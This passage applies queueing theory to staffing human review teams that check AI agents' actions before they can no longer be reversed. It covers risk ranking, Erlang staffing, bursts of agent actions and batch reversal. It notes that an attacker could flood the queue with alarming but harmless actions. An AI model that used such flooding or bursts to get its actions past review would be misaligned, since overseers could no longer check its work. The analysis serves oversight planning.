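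People affected by low-ranked actions may reasonably object if reviewers never reach them. A customer whose small refund went to the wrong account isn't helped when reviewers prevent larger losses elsewhere. This starvation also leaves the team without evidence about whether low-ranked actions are as safe as their scores indicate, which is one reason to add random audits.

### Errors in the risk score

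The opening example assumes that the team knows which 40 actions are risky. In practice, the team relies on a score, perhaps from another AI model, and some scores will be wrong. Suppose 8 of the 40 risky actions get low scores and 8 of the safe ones get high scores. The team still reviews the 40 actions with high scores and 10 of the 80 with low scores.

| Group, by score | Truly risky | Truly low-risk | Errors per hour | Share reviewed | Errors caught |
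|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High score | 32 | 8 | 1.64 | 100% | 1.64 |
| Low score | 8 | 72 | 0.76 | 12.5% | 0.095 |
| Total | 40 | 80 | 2.40 | 42% | 1.735 |

The share of errors caught falls from 85% to 72%, still well above the 42% caught when the team reviews actions in arrival order. But each of the 8 misjudged actions has only a 12.5% chance of being reviewed, compared with 42% if the team ignored the scores.

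With random mistakes of this kind, risk-first review loses its advantage only when about 27 of the 40 risky actions have low scores, which is the number expected if scores were assigned at random. Even a mediocre scoring method is therefore useful on average.

Mistakes that share a cause are more dangerous. Suppose a new fault makes an agent pay half of one supplier's invoices twice. These payments look routine and get low scores, so 20 of the 80 low-scored actions each hour have a 50% chance of being wrong. The total rises to 12.3 errors an hour. Risk-first review catches 27% of them, while reviewing in arrival order catches 42%. The reviewers would probably notice the fault within a few hours, since they still inspect 10 low-scored actions an hour. If the high-scored actions took up all their time, they might never notice it.

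Gocmen and colleagues tested some errors of both kinds. Their method kept its advantage when they added random errors to the violation probabilities. They also proved that the extra harm grows at most in proportion to the largest error in the index. In another test, where the initial probabilities were inaccurate and new information arrived over time, a version that updated the probabilities did much better than the rules that didn't. This suggests that review teams would benefit from feeding each confirmed error back into the scores quickly.

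### The limit on rules without foresight

Even with perfect scores, a reviewer has to choose before she knows what will arrive next. *On the Competitiveness of On-Line Scheduling of Unit-Length Packets with Hard Deadlines* (Hajek, 2001) shows how much this can worsen the outcome when every job takes the same time.

Suppose a reviewer has two actions waiting. One has an expected loss of $100 and expires unless she starts it now. The other has an expected loss of $241 and can wait until after one other review. If she takes the larger one and nothing else arrives, she prevents $241 of a possible $341, or 71%. If she takes the smaller one, another $241 action may arrive with the same deadline as the one still waiting. She can then review only one of them, preventing $341 of a possible $482, which is also 71%. Hajek continues this pattern with larger and larger expected losses to prove that no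 rule without foresight can guarantee more than 61.8% of the best possible result.

Always taking the most valuable job, regardless of deadlines, guarantees at least half the value that a scheduler with perfect foresight would achieve. Whenever that scheduler handles a job that this rule misses, the rule must be handling another job worth at least as much at the same moment. Those missed jobs are therefore worth no more in total than the ones the rule completes. Veselý and colleagues later closed the gap between 50% and 61.8% with a rule that weighs the value of the next job against that of the job that would replace it in their plan.

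Their guarantee also holds for several servers that start jobs at the same time, so it would cover a team of 10 if all reviews took equally long. They report that no rule can guarantee more than 80%, however many servers there are. The 61.8% limit for a single server doesn't apply when all windows are equal.

The limit is much lower if jobs vary in length. Baruah, Koren and colleagues prove in *On the competitiveness of on-line real-time task scheduling* (1992) that under overload no rule without foresight can guarantee more than 25% of the best possible value. The proof assumes a single processor that can drop one job for another with no overhead. A job's length, value and deadline become known when it arrives, and a late or unfinished job is worth nothing. Jobs can arrive in the worst possible pattern, chosen in response to the scheduler's decisions. For two processors, the limit is 50%.

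An earlier conference paper, Baruah, Koren and colleagues' *On-line Scheduling in the Presence of Overload* (1991), explains how the opponent wins. In one example, the opponent offers a series of jobs that take 1, 3, 8, 20 and 48 minutes, each worth its length. None can wait, and each arrives just before the previous one is due to finish, so the worker must abandon one job to start the next. During each job, the opponent also offers a stream of tiny jobs with the same total value. If the worker finishes the 8-minute job, the opponent ends the series with the 20-minute one. With foresight, she could have done tiny jobs for the first 12 minutes and then the 20-minute job, for a total value of 32, four times what she got. If she keeps switching to the next job instead, the opponent can use a series that grows slightly more slowly and stop when her last job is worth little more than a quarter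 of what she could have had.

When the value per minute of work differs between tasks by a factor of up to k, the limit falls to 1/(1 + √k)². In the opening example, the riskier actions are worth ten times as much per minute as the others, so k = 10 and the limit is 5.8% (the conference paper gives 2.8%, apparently an error). But the team's reviews all take the same time on average, so Hajek's guarantee of one-half is probably closer to its situation.

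These limits describe the worst case, and Hajek notes that the arrival patterns behind them may be rare in practice. An attacker who could flood the queue with alarming but harmless actions might produce something closer to those patterns than chance would. The 25% limit also depends on very tight deadlines, and Baruah and Haritsa's *Scheduling for overload in real-time systems* shows that better guarantees are possible when deadlines leave more room. In the running example, a 24-hour usable window is 120 times as long as the average review. The remittance rule's 18 minutes leave far less room, so a reviewer who chooses the wrong case there is less likely to reach the right one in time.

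## How many reviewers a deadline requires

Ranking the queue by risk makes better use of a team's reviews, but completing more reviews requires more reviewers or faster ones. A manager can use Erlang's waiting-time formula to decide how many reviewers she needs. She chooses a usable window D and the largest late share she will accept. She starts with the smallest team whose capacity exceeds the arrival rate and adds reviewers one at a time until the formula gives a late share within that limit. At 45 actions an hour, the smallest possible team is 10, because nine reviewers would have a load of exactly 1. The table gives the results for a 30-minute window if the team keeps expired actions in the queue.

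| Reviewers | Capacity per hour | Must wait | Late share | Missed deadlines per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 67% | 5.5% | 59 |
| 11 | 55 | 43% | 0.3% | 3 |
| 12 | 60 | 27% | 0.01% | 0.2 |

Adding an eleventh reviewer increases capacity by only 10% but cuts the late share by a factor of 19. It raises the team's spare capacity from 2.5 to 5 reviews per window, which alone divides the late share by 12. The rest of the reduction comes from fewer actions having to wait at all.

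Further reviewers bring much smaller gains. The eleventh, a position staffed 24 hours a day by just over four people on 40-hour contracts, prevents 56 missed deadlines a day, or one for every 26 minutes of reviewer time. The twelfth prevents about three a day, or one for every 8 hours. If one action in 20 is wrong, each additional error that the team reaches in time takes about 8.5 hours of the eleventh reviewer's time, or about 160 hours of the twelfth's.

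The team needs more reviewers as the window gets shorter. To start 99% of reviews in time at 45 actions an hour, it needs 10 people for a 24-hour window, 11 for 30 minutes, 12 for the 18 minutes that the US remittance rule leaves, and 14 for 6 minutes. If at least 99% of reviews had to start immediately, it would need 18.

### The square-root rule and pooled teams

Managers of large teams often use a simpler rule. The offered work, a = λ/μ, is the average number of busy reviewers. With an unlimited supply of reviewers and memoryless arrivals, the number busy at any moment would vary around a with a standard deviation of √a. Square-root staffing adds a buffer in proportion to that variation:

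s = a + β√a.

Qin (2018), in *Many Server Queueing Models with Heterogeneous Servers and Parameter Uncertainty*, calls the second term "safety staffing". The manager chooses β according to how much waiting she will accept. The idea goes back to Erlang, and Halfin and Whitt (1981), in *Heavy-Traffic Limits for Queues with Many Exponential Servers*, gave it a rigorous basis. They proved that as the workload and the team grow together under this rule, the probability of having to wait approaches

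g(β) = 1 / (1 + βΦ(β)/φ(β)),

where φ is the bell curve of the standard normal distribution and Φ is the area under it to the left of β. If the buffer grows more slowly than √a, almost everyone eventually waits. If it grows faster, almost nobody does.

With a = 9, a team of 12 has β = 1. The limit formula then gives a 22% chance of a wait, while the exact figure is 27%. Van Leeuwaarden and colleagues report a proof that the limit is never higher than the exact value, so a manager who relies on it may be slightly understaffed. But in their tests, the rule never differed from the exact staffing level by more than one server.

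The next table compares two targets for teams of very different sizes. The percentages show the buffer as a share of the offered work.

| Actions per hour | Offered work | Reviewers so that at most 20% of actions wait | Reviewers so that 99% start within 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 9 | 13 (44%) | 11 (22%) |
| 450 | 90 | 101 (12%) | 92 (2%) |
| 4,500 | 900 | 933 (4%) | 902 (0.2%) |

Large teams need proportionally less spare capacity because independent fluctuations in workload partly cancel out. When one group of users sends unusually many actions, another is likely to send fewer. If the aim is to limit how many actions wait, a team with a hundred times the workload needs only about ten times the spare capacity.

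With a deadline of 30 minutes, the buffer barely has to grow at all. The 4.6 spare reviews per window that hold the late share to about 1% are the same for any team size. Each reviewer above the offered work supplies μD of them, so the team meets the limit whenever

s ≥ a + 4.6/(μD).

In the running example, one person completes 2.5 reviews in 30 minutes (μD = 2.5), so 1.84 reviewers above the offered work are enough at any scale. Mathijsen calls a fixed buffer like this efficiency-driven, because most customers of a large system then have to wait. With 4,500 actions an hour and 902 reviewers, 92% of actions would have to wait, but the average wait would be under 6 minutes and only 0.6% would wait more than half an hour.

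The square-root rule suits call centres better because their deadlines are much shorter than a typical call. Technion's *QED (QD, ED) Queues*, a lecture on service engineering, covers both the rule and the industry's 80–20 target of answering 80% of calls within 20 seconds. A centre with that target must ensure that most callers find a free operator at once.

An organisation gets the benefit of size only if it pools its reviewers. Ten departments that each receive 45 actions an hour and run separate queues would need 110 reviewers in total to start 99% of reviews within 30 minutes, while one team with a shared queue would need 92. But a shared queue requires every reviewer to be able to judge every department's actions, and a specialist in payments may be slow or unreliable with database changes. Training reviewers for a second type of action might be a useful compromise.

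### Staffing when expired actions leave the queue

Garnett, Mandelbaum and Reiman (2002), in *Designing a call center with impatient customers*, point out that standard staffing models leave out callers who hang up. They study the simplest case, memoryless patience. The square-root rule still applies, but β can be zero or negative because a queue that people leave can't grow without limit.

With 45 actions an hour and a 30-minute window, the review team needs at least one fewer person to meet each of the following targets if it discards expired actions.

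| Share inspected in time | Reviewers if expired actions stay | Reviewers if the team discards them |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 9 |
| 95% | 11 | 9 |
| 99% | 11 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 12 | 11 |

Nine reviewers have no spare capacity on average, yet they would miss only 3.7% of deadlines if every window were the same length. If windows instead closed at random after an average of 30 minutes, nine reviewers working in arrival order would miss about 10%, because some windows would close almost immediately. The difference remains with a larger team. With 4,500 actions an hour, 900 reviewers would miss about 1% of deadlines with random windows but only 0.04% with fixed ones. Remittances are closer to the random case because their windows can close early.

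Mandelbaum and Zeltyn (2009), in *Staffing Many-Server Queues with Impatient Customers*, allow any distribution of patience and look for the smallest team that meets a given target. If the target limits how many customers wait longer than T, their staffing level for a large system can take the form

s ≈ (1 − G(T))a + δ√a,

where G(T) is the share of customers whose patience is shorter than T, and the manager sets δ to match the target. By time T those customers have already left, so the team has to serve only the rest.

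Copying this target would be a mistake in a review queue because it can leave out actions that expire early, just as a 10-minute target for calls leaves out a caller who hangs up after 5 minutes. Suppose a fifth of the agent's actions have 18-minute windows and the rest have 24 hours. A manager who asked only that few actions wait longer than 30 minutes could let all the urgent actions expire and plan for 7.2 reviewers plus a buffer, instead of 9 plus a buffer. The target therefore has to count every expired action as a failure. The ceiling C/λ then applies, and the team needs at least (1 − ε)a reviewers to keep the expired share below ε.

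### When nobody knows the daily rate

A buffer of two reviewers on a workload of 900 is enough only if the manager knows the arrival rate to within a fraction of a percent. Real forecasts are much less accurate. Bassamboo, Randhawa and Zeevi (2010), in *Capacity Sizing Under Parameter Uncertainty*, examined a year of calls to a European retail bank between 8 and 10 in the morning. For a given weekday, the standard deviation of the number of calls from week to week was 22% to 34% of the average. It would have been about 3.5% if arrivals had been memoryless with a fixed rate. On Sundays, when few people called, the standard deviation was 148% of the average.

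Suppose the arrival rate in the running example varies from day to day along a bell curve, with a mean of 45 an hour and a standard deviation of 9 (20%). A capacity of 50 an hour is 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, so it falls short on 29% of days. If the rate were 45 every day, random variation would push arrivals above the daily capacity of 1,200 actions on fewer than 0.02% of days.

| Reviewers | Days with more arrivals than capacity | Minimum share missed, 30-minute window | Late share at a steady 45 an hour |
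|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29% | 3.6% | 5.5% |
| 11 | 13% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| 12 | 5% | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| 13 | 1.3% | 0.1% | Under 0.001% |

The third column includes only the actions that exceed the team's capacity on busy days, so it applies even if the team discards expired actions and reviews in the best order. Eleven reviewers comfortably meet a 99% target when the rate is steady, but they can't meet it when the rate varies this much.

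A long window protects the team only if busy days are isolated. A 24-hour window allows a backlog of 1,200 actions. If each day's rate is independent of the last, I estimate that the team of 10 exceeds that limit on about 1 day in 900. But if a high or low rate lasts for a week, roughly 1 week in 5 would end with the backlog over the limit. A popular new feature could easily raise an agent's workload for that long.

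Bassamboo and colleagues set capacity by treating it as a newsvendor problem, named after a seller who must order newspapers before knowing how many people will want one. Capacity for one more review per hour costs the same whether or not the team uses it. It prevents a loss only when arrivals exceed the existing capacity. If all the harm occurs when an action expires, it is worth adding capacity until

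P(arrival rate > C) = cost of a review / expected loss from an expired action.

In the general version, customers also incur a cost while they wait, which increases the loss in the denominator. If a reviewer costs $50 an hour, a 12-minute review costs $10, and the formula gives the following team sizes.

| Expected loss per expired action | Acceptable share of days with too little capacity | Capacity per hour | Reviewers |
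|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 50% | 45 | 9.0 |
| $50 | 20% | 52.6 | 10.5 |
| $100 | 10% | 56.5 | 11.3 |
| $1,000 | 1% | 65.9 | 13.2 |

An expected loss of $100 could mean a 5% chance of a $2,000 error. Ten reviewers would be the right number if the expected loss were about $35. If it were below $10, the formula would give zero reviewers, because a review would cost more than it could save.

The formula ignores random variation around each day's rate, but Bassamboo and colleagues found that this often matters little. In one test, demand was equally likely to require anywhere between 25 and 50 busy servers. The formula prescribed 43 servers, which cost 0.9% more than the best number, 46. When demand was known to require exactly 37.5 busy servers, the same method prescribed 37, which cost 10.9% more than the best number, 42. The method worked better with uncertain demand because the rate was seldom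 close enough to capacity for small fluctuations to matter.

Their rule of thumb is to compare the uncertainty in the rate with 1/√a. A manager can use the newsvendor formula alone if the uncertainty is clearly larger, but may need an extra square-root buffer if it is smaller. For the team in the example, 1/√9 is 33%, which is more than the 20% uncertainty, so the figures in the table are probably a little low for a short window. The two would be equal at 125 actions an hour. A 24-hour window smooths out most random variation, so uncertainty about the rate probably matters more there, even for a small team.

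This uncertainty also limits the benefit of pooling. With an offered work of 900, random variation amounts to about 30 reviewers, but a 20% forecast error amounts to 180. Pooling reduces forecast errors only when they are independent. If departments use the same agent, a software update could raise all their workloads at once.

A target that covers only the average day can also leave the team badly short on busy ones. *Staffing call-centers with uncertain demand forecasts* (2010) proposes staffing levels that meet the target with high probability when demand is uncertain. Suppose a manager wants 99% of reviews to start within 30 minutes on at least 95% of days. She has to plan for about 60 actions an hour, which takes 14 reviewers if expired actions stay in the queue and 13 if the team discards them. *Universally optimal staffing for Erlang-A queues facing uncertain arrival rates* (Koçağa,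 2025) studies a similar problem for a single queue with impatient customers, where the manager must choose the staffing level before knowing the arrival rate.

Capacity can be uncertain too. Qin models teams whose members work at different, randomly drawn speeds, and shows that the same number of servers can provide ample or inadequate capacity. If reviewers average 5 reviews an hour, with an assumed standard deviation of 1 between people, a team of 10 averages 50 reviews an hour, with a standard deviation of about 3. Around 6% of such teams could not keep up with 45 actions an hour. A manager should therefore measure the actual team's capacity, especially if the team is small.

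### Shifts and weekends

A rota can follow predictable variation in arrivals. In the earlier example of a daily cycle, 60 actions arrived per hour for 12 hours and 30 per hour for the other 12. To start 99% of reviews within 30 minutes, the team needs 14 people in the busy half and 8 in the quiet half. The average is 11, the same number needed for a steady 45 actions per hour. A rota with equal shifts would need 14 people at all times.

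The work lags slightly behind the arrivals, because reviewers are still busy with earlier actions when the rate changes. Van Leeuwaarden and colleagues describe a method from Jennings and others that uses the average amount of work actually in progress,

R(t) = ∫₀^∞ λ(t − u)e^(−μu) du,

and applies the square-root rule to R(t) at each moment. When arrivals double from 30 to 60 an hour, R rises from 6 towards 12 and reaches 9.8 after 12 minutes and 11.7 after 36. With short reviews, a manager can safely ignore the lag. If reviews took several hours, it would affect when the larger shift should start.

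Adding reviewers does not help when an action's whole reversal window falls on a night or weekend when nobody is working. Suppose agents run continuously but reviewers work only from 9:00 to 17:00 on weekdays, which leaves a 64-hour gap each weekend. Any action with a 24-hour window taken between 17:00 on Friday and 9:00 on Sunday expires before a reviewer returns. That period is 40 of the week's 168 hours, so if actions are spread evenly over the week, about 24% of them expire unseen.

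| Hours worked | No working time in a 30-minute window | No working time in a 24-hour window | No working time in a 48-hour window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00–17:00, Monday to Friday | 75% | 24% | 10% |
| 9:00–17:00, Monday to Saturday | 70% | 10% | None |
| 9:00–17:00, every day | 65% | None | None |

If 45 actions occur every hour, a weekday team has 40 working hours to review the 5,760 that occur between 9:00 on Sunday and 17:00 on Friday, or 76% of the week's total. By smooth-flow arithmetic, the team would need about 29 reviewers to reach these within 24 hours. The remaining 1,800 actions expire over the weekend, so adding weekday reviewers wouldn't help reach them. A public holiday on Monday would raise the unreachable share for that week from 24% to 38%.

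Longer windows can solve this problem, though they can't fix a lasting overload. If an organisation extended its Snowflake retention period from one day to four, reviewers would have enough time to reach every database change after a normal weekend. It would then need about 38 weekday reviewers instead of 29, because the weekend's actions would join the queue on Monday instead of expiring. For payments and messages with short windows, night-time actions can be inspected in time only if someone works at night. A small night shift could at least cover the riskiest actions.

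### Testing a rota by simulation

Formulas become less useful when arrival rates change, reviewers have different skills and cases move between queues. Facebook's content moderation had all three complications. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes the simulator that the company built to plan the work of thousands of reviewers.

The paper explains why published results for cμ rules were not a reliable guide at Facebook. Those results assume steady arrival and service rates and enough capacity for the workload, and neither was true there. They also assume that the cost of delay follows a smooth curve and is known when a job arrives, but nobody knew how severe a violation was until a reviewer had looked at it. Live experiments were difficult because reviewers worked on several queues, so a change to one could affect the others.

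The simulator replays historical jobs with their real arrival times, review times and transfers between queues. It also uses records of when reviewers logged in and which jobs they had the skills to do. These records matter because people don't spend a whole shift reviewing. Makhijani and colleagues suggest estimating inactive time from periods without mouse or keyboard activity. The staffing number in Erlang's formula includes only available reviewers, so if reviewers were away from the queue for 15% of their shifts, a rota would need 13 people to keep 11 available on average.

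In one example, planners considered moving a queue from reviewers in India and the Philippines to a team in Texas. The simulator compared the two arrangements using the same total reviewer hours for each.

| Arrangement | Reviewer hours | Hours spent on jobs | Utilisation | Average turnaround |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing | 1,660 | 1,601 | 96.4% | 189 seconds |
| Queue moved to Texas | 1,660 | 1,653 | 99.6% | 1,343 seconds |

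Utilisation, the share of available time that reviewers spend on jobs, rose by only about 3 percentage points, but the average turnaround rose by a factor of 7, from about 3 minutes to 22. Turnaround rose this much because unused time fell by a factor of about 8, from 59 hours to 7. This is close to what Erlang's formula implies for a busy team, where the average wait is roughly inversely proportional to spare capacity.

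Makhijani and colleagues warn that the paper's plots use simulated data with disguised axes, although they say the hours in this example are based on historical data. They don't compare the simulator's predictions with what happened after a real change. The example is therefore better evidence that waits can rise sharply near full capacity than of how large an increase to expect.

A small review team could run a simpler version of this test with a log of when actions arrived, how long reviews took and when each window closed. Replaying a month of actions against several rotas would show how many deadlines each would have missed. The replay would also preserve the clustering of agents' actions, which Erlang's formula and the square-root rule both leave out.

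## Bursts of actions

Actions that share a cause can reach the review queue almost at once and fill it before anyone has time to react, whereas day-to-day changes in volume usually build up over hours. If a company runs 3,000 agents from one instruction file and someone introduces an error into it, thousands of wrong actions may enter the queue within an hour. This adds only two and a half days of work for a team of 10, but the team can miss deadlines for weeks afterwards.

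### Why agents' actions cluster

Moltbook is a social network whose members are AI agents. By default, each agent fetches an instruction file from the platform every 30 minutes and follows it step by step. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) traced three large shifts in volume over 40 days to changes in the instructions. In one shift, new posts surged to 148,897 a day while comments fell below 10,000. In another, daily posts halved. The study was observational and the platform's population was changing quickly, so other causes may have contributed. Some edits had no effect. Agents ignored general advice such as "upvote good posts" until it became an explicit step in their checklist.

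Individual agents also act in bursts. The most active one in the study took 58,995 actions, with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. Had the actions been independent, the median gap would have been about a second even if they had all occurred within one day. Zerhoudi and colleagues also pooled the gaps of the 100 most active agents and rejected the memoryless pattern. That test is weaker evidence, because pooled gaps from agents that work at different speeds would not fit the pattern even if each agent's actions were memoryless.

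Schedules can cluster actions too. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a maintenance routine that starts at 2:00 each night and assigns a separate agent to each software problem that looks fixable, with a limit of 15 minutes each. Another agent checks the fixes and sends the ones it rejects to a human inbox, so people find all of the night's rejected fixes there in the morning.

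Agents that share a schedule don't necessarily act at the same moment. In *Fast Response or Silence*, Eziz (2026) looked for a four-hour cycle in Moltbook's first week, because commentators had said the agents checked in every four hours. The result was 0.03 on a scale from 0 (no synchronisation) to 1 (every event at the same point in the cycle), probably because the agents' clocks started at different times. This test could have missed a 30-minute cycle.

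In *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that 36% of 1.42 million tasks on a large commercial platform for general-purpose agents started automatically. These were spread more evenly over the day than the tasks that users started. Most recurring tasks belonged to groups that typically repeated at least every half hour. Frequent small jobs like these probably give reviewers a steadier flow of work than one nightly run would.

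Requests to language models are also bursty. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.48 billion of them in *FineServe* and found that the busiest 5% of seconds carried between about 9.5% and 18% of an hour's requests. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) reports that for many models, busy periods tend to follow busy periods. These longer runs matter more to a review team than busy seconds do, because a busy second followed by a quiet one makes no difference to a queue measured in minutes. Many of these requests lead to no action that anyone would review, so neither study measures how bursty a review queue would be.

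### Measuring the clustering

The index of dispersion measures how strongly arrivals cluster. To calculate it, a manager counts the arrivals in many periods of equal length and divides the variance of the counts by their mean:

I(t) = variance of arrivals in a period of length t / average arrivals in that period.

For memoryless arrivals, the index is 1 for a period of any length. Boxma, Heemskerk and Mandjes (2019), in *Single-server queues under overdispersion in the heavy-traffic regime*, call arrivals overdispersed when the variance of their number exceeds the mean, that is, when the index is greater than 1. The index is about 7 for the five irregular hours in the earlier overload example, which had 30, 70, 60, 40 and 75 arrivals, but a reliable estimate would need far more than five counts.

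For clustered arrivals, the index tends to grow with the length of the period until the period is much longer than a typical burst. Suppose a faulty update causes 60 extra actions, spread over an hour at one a minute. The average count per minute rises only from 0.75 to 1.75, which is hard to distinguish from chance, but the hourly count jumps from 45 to 105.

In *A Robust Queueing Network Analyzer Based on Indices of Dispersion*, Whitt and You (2020) explain that when a single server is near capacity, the average amount of waiting work depends on the index of dispersion over very long periods. At light loads, long-run clustering has little effect because the queue empties before the next busy spell can add to it.

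### Batches and chain reactions

The simplest model of clustering is a batch, in which one trigger produces several actions at once. If the triggers are memoryless and B is the number of actions each one produces, the index is

I = E[B²] / E[B].

With batches of exactly 100 actions, the index is 100. Rare large batches also raise the index. If 99 triggers in 100 produce a single action and the other produces 100, the average batch contains about two actions, but the index is about 51.

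In other cases, each action makes further actions more likely. A failed database change may prompt an agent to retry it, and each retry may prompt other agents to respond. The Hawkes process, which Alan Hawkes introduced in 1971, describes arrivals of this kind. Daw and Pender (2017), in *Queues Driven by Hawkes Processes*, use a version in which the arrival rate at time t is

λ(t) = λ₀ + α Σ e^(−β(t − tᵢ)),

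where λ₀ is the baseline rate and the sum covers all earlier arrivals, at times tᵢ. Each arrival raises the rate by α, and the increase then fades at rate β. On average, an arrival directly causes n = α/β others. If n is below 1, each chain of arrivals eventually dies out. The average rate is then λ₀/(1 − n), as *Functional central limit theorems for stationary Hawkes processes* (2016) also states for a more general version. Dividing Daw and Pender's long-run variance by the mean gives an index of

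I = 1 / (1 − n)².

If each action causes 0.9 others on average, a baseline of 4.5 actions an hour grows to 45, and the index is 100. The average chain contains only 10 actions, but the index is as high as for fixed batches of 100 because chains vary greatly in length and a few very long ones account for most of the variance.

On Moltbook, bursts looked more like batches than chain reactions. Eziz found that posts with at least one comment drew 5.6 direct replies on average, but each of those replies drew an average of only 0.15 more. Half of the replies to comments came within 4.55 seconds. If each action caused an average of 0.15 others (n = 0.15), the chain reaction alone would raise the index to about 1.4. Agents that retry failed work may behave differently, so an organisation would have to estimate n from its own logs.

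Daw and Pender calculate queue lengths for an unlimited number of servers, where nobody waits. With a limited number, exact results are hard to obtain even for one server, according to *Steady-State Analysis and Online Learning for Queues with Hawkes Arrivals* (2023), and researchers have turned to simulation.

### The largest burst the team can absorb

A burst that reaches an empty queue all at once has the same limit as a gradual overload. If the team reviews actions in arrival order, it starts reviewing the last of N actions after about N/C hours, so it can handle at most C × D actions, which is 1,200 with a 24-hour window or 25 with a 30-minute one. If all 10 reviewers are free when the burst arrives, they start 10 reviews at once, which raises the 30-minute limit to about 35 on average and barely affects the 24-hour limit.

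Any existing backlog reduces the limit by the same number of actions. After absorbing a burst of 1,200, a team that receives 45 other actions an hour has only 5 spare reviews an hour, so it needs 10 days to empty the queue. If a second burst of 1,200 arrived after one day, 1,080 actions would still be waiting. The team could review only 120 of the new actions in time, and the other 1,080 would expire. With a 24-hour window, this team can therefore absorb a full-sized burst only about once every 10 days.

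### Recovery from a burst of 3,000

A burst of 3,000 actions exceeds the 24-hour limit by 1,800. If the burst reaches an empty queue and 45 other actions an hour keep arriving, the number of missed deadlines depends heavily on the order of review.

If the team works in arrival order and keeps expired actions, it reviews 1,200 of the burst in time and the other 1,800 late. The late reviews take 36 hours, during which another 1,620 actions arrive. These will also be late, and reviewing them takes long enough for 1,458 more to arrive. Each round is 0.9 times the size of the one before, because the load is 0.9. The total is

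1,800 × (1 + ρ + ρ² + …) = 1,800 / (1 − ρ) = 18,000.

The same result follows from the backlog. It starts at 3,000 and shrinks by 5 an hour, so it takes 360 hours to reach 1,200, the most the team can review within 24 hours. All 16,200 ordinary actions that arrive during that time miss their deadlines, along with 1,800 from the burst. In general, a burst of N actions, where N > CD, causes (N − CD)/(1 − ρ) missed deadlines.

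If the team discards expired actions, it loses only the 1,800. After 24 hours it drops them and turns to the ordinary actions that have arrived since the burst. The oldest of these are about to expire, but the team works slightly faster than new actions arrive, so it stays just ahead of the deadlines. Random variation would probably cause about 10 further misses. No review order can lose fewer than 1,800, because the team can start only 1,200 reviews before the entire burst expires.

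If the team reviews the newest actions first, ordinary actions that arrive after the burst go ahead of it. They use 45 of the team's 50 reviews an hour, so in 24 hours the team reviews only 120 actions from the burst and the other 2,880 expire. The table shows how the number of missed deadlines varies with the rate of ordinary arrivals.

| Other arrivals per hour | Multiplier, 1/(1 − ρ) | Arrival order, expired kept | Arrival order, expired discarded | Newest first |
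|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 | 9,000 | 1,800 | 2,760 |
| 45 | 10 | 18,000 | 1,800 | 2,880 |
| 48 | 25 | 45,000 | 1,800 | 2,952 |
| 49 | 50 | 90,000 | 1,800 | 2,976 |

At 49 actions an hour, new arrivals would keep missing their deadlines for 75 days. Few organisations have an arrival rate that stays steady for that long, so the last two rows are rough estimates.

At 45 reviews an hour, newest first misses 1,080 more deadlines than arrival order with discarding, but the burst barely changes the waiting times of ordinary actions, most of which still get a review within minutes. In arrival order, an ordinary action that arrives just after the burst waits almost 24 hours, and one that arrives five days later still waits 12. A team might reasonably accept the extra misses if its ordinary actions become harder to undo with time.

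With a 30-minute window, the order of review makes little difference to the burst itself, because nearly all 3,000 actions expire whatever the team does. But keeping the expired actions in the queue would cause about 29,750 missed deadlines in total, and new arrivals would be reviewed late for almost 25 days.

### Regular batches

A team can also miss deadlines even when no single burst exceeds its limit. Suppose all 45 actions an hour arrive in batches of 100, with memoryless gaps that average 2 hours 13 minutes. The team could clear 12 batches arriving at once within a 24-hour window, but sometimes several arrive before it has cleared the earlier ones.

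A heavy-traffic approximation, meaning one that becomes exact as the load approaches 1, gives an estimate. It treats the team as one reviewer who works ten times as fast. Whitt and You's result for the average waiting work then leads to

W ≈ (1/C) × ρ/(1 − ρ) × (I + c_s²)/2.

This is Kingman's formula with the long-run index in place of c_a², so it takes account of the clusters that the original leaves out. With an index of 100 and memoryless review times, the average wait is about 9.1 hours. Near capacity, waits have roughly an exponential distribution, so the late share without discarding is

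e^(−D/W) = e^(−24/9.1) ≈ 7%.

With batches of 100, the team would miss about 77 deadlines a day, or 7%, but almost none if the same actions arrived one at a time. By the same approximation, 0.5% of reviews would run past 24 hours with batches of 50, and 27% with batches of 200. If the team discarded expired actions, the share of missed deadlines with batches of 100 would fall to about 1%.

At a load of 0.9, the approximation slightly underestimates the late share because it leaves out the time an action spends behind others in its own batch, which averages about an hour. An exact calculation for the single fast reviewer gives a late share of about 9%. The approximation also assumes review in arrival order and becomes unreliable when one batch is a large part of what the team can handle. It is less accurate for a chain reaction with the same index, especially if the chains last for many hours.

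The timing of the batches matters as much as their size. If one batch of 100 arrived exactly every 2 hours 13 minutes, the team would normally finish each batch in about two hours, before the next one came, and no review would come near the 24-hour limit. Even on this schedule, the team could start only about a third of each batch within a 30-minute window.

### Reviewing and reversing a group

Reviewers may be unable to inspect every item in a large burst even if they work much faster than the team in the example. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers a July incident at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in just over five days. Reviewing these would take ten people about 117 hours at an assumed minute each, or 58 days of round-the-clock work at 12 minutes each. Because of the volume,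 the investigators, from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

When many actions share a cause, a reviewer can learn about all of them by inspecting a few. Suppose a burst of 3,000 actions follows a software update. One update in 50 is faulty and makes 90% of the resulting actions wrong, while 1% are wrong after a sound update. If the first randomly chosen action is wrong, the chance that the update is faulty rises from 2% to 65%. If the second is wrong too, it exceeds 99%. If errors were independent, a reviewer who found two would learn nothing about the other 2,998 actions.

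The 10 reviewers can inspect 10 actions in about 12 minutes, which is usually enough to detect a fault that affects almost every action. But if only 5% of the actions are wrong, the team needs 59 random reviews, or about 70 minutes, for a 95% chance of finding at least one error. The sample should come from the whole burst, because the most recent actions may all belong to one agent.

Once reviewers have found the cause, they can reverse the whole group instead of inspecting each action. This also undoes any good actions in the group. Write p for the share that is wrong, L for the loss from leaving a wrong action in place and G for the cost of undoing a good one. Reversing everything is better than leaving everything alone if pL > (1 − p)G, or

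p > G / (G + L).

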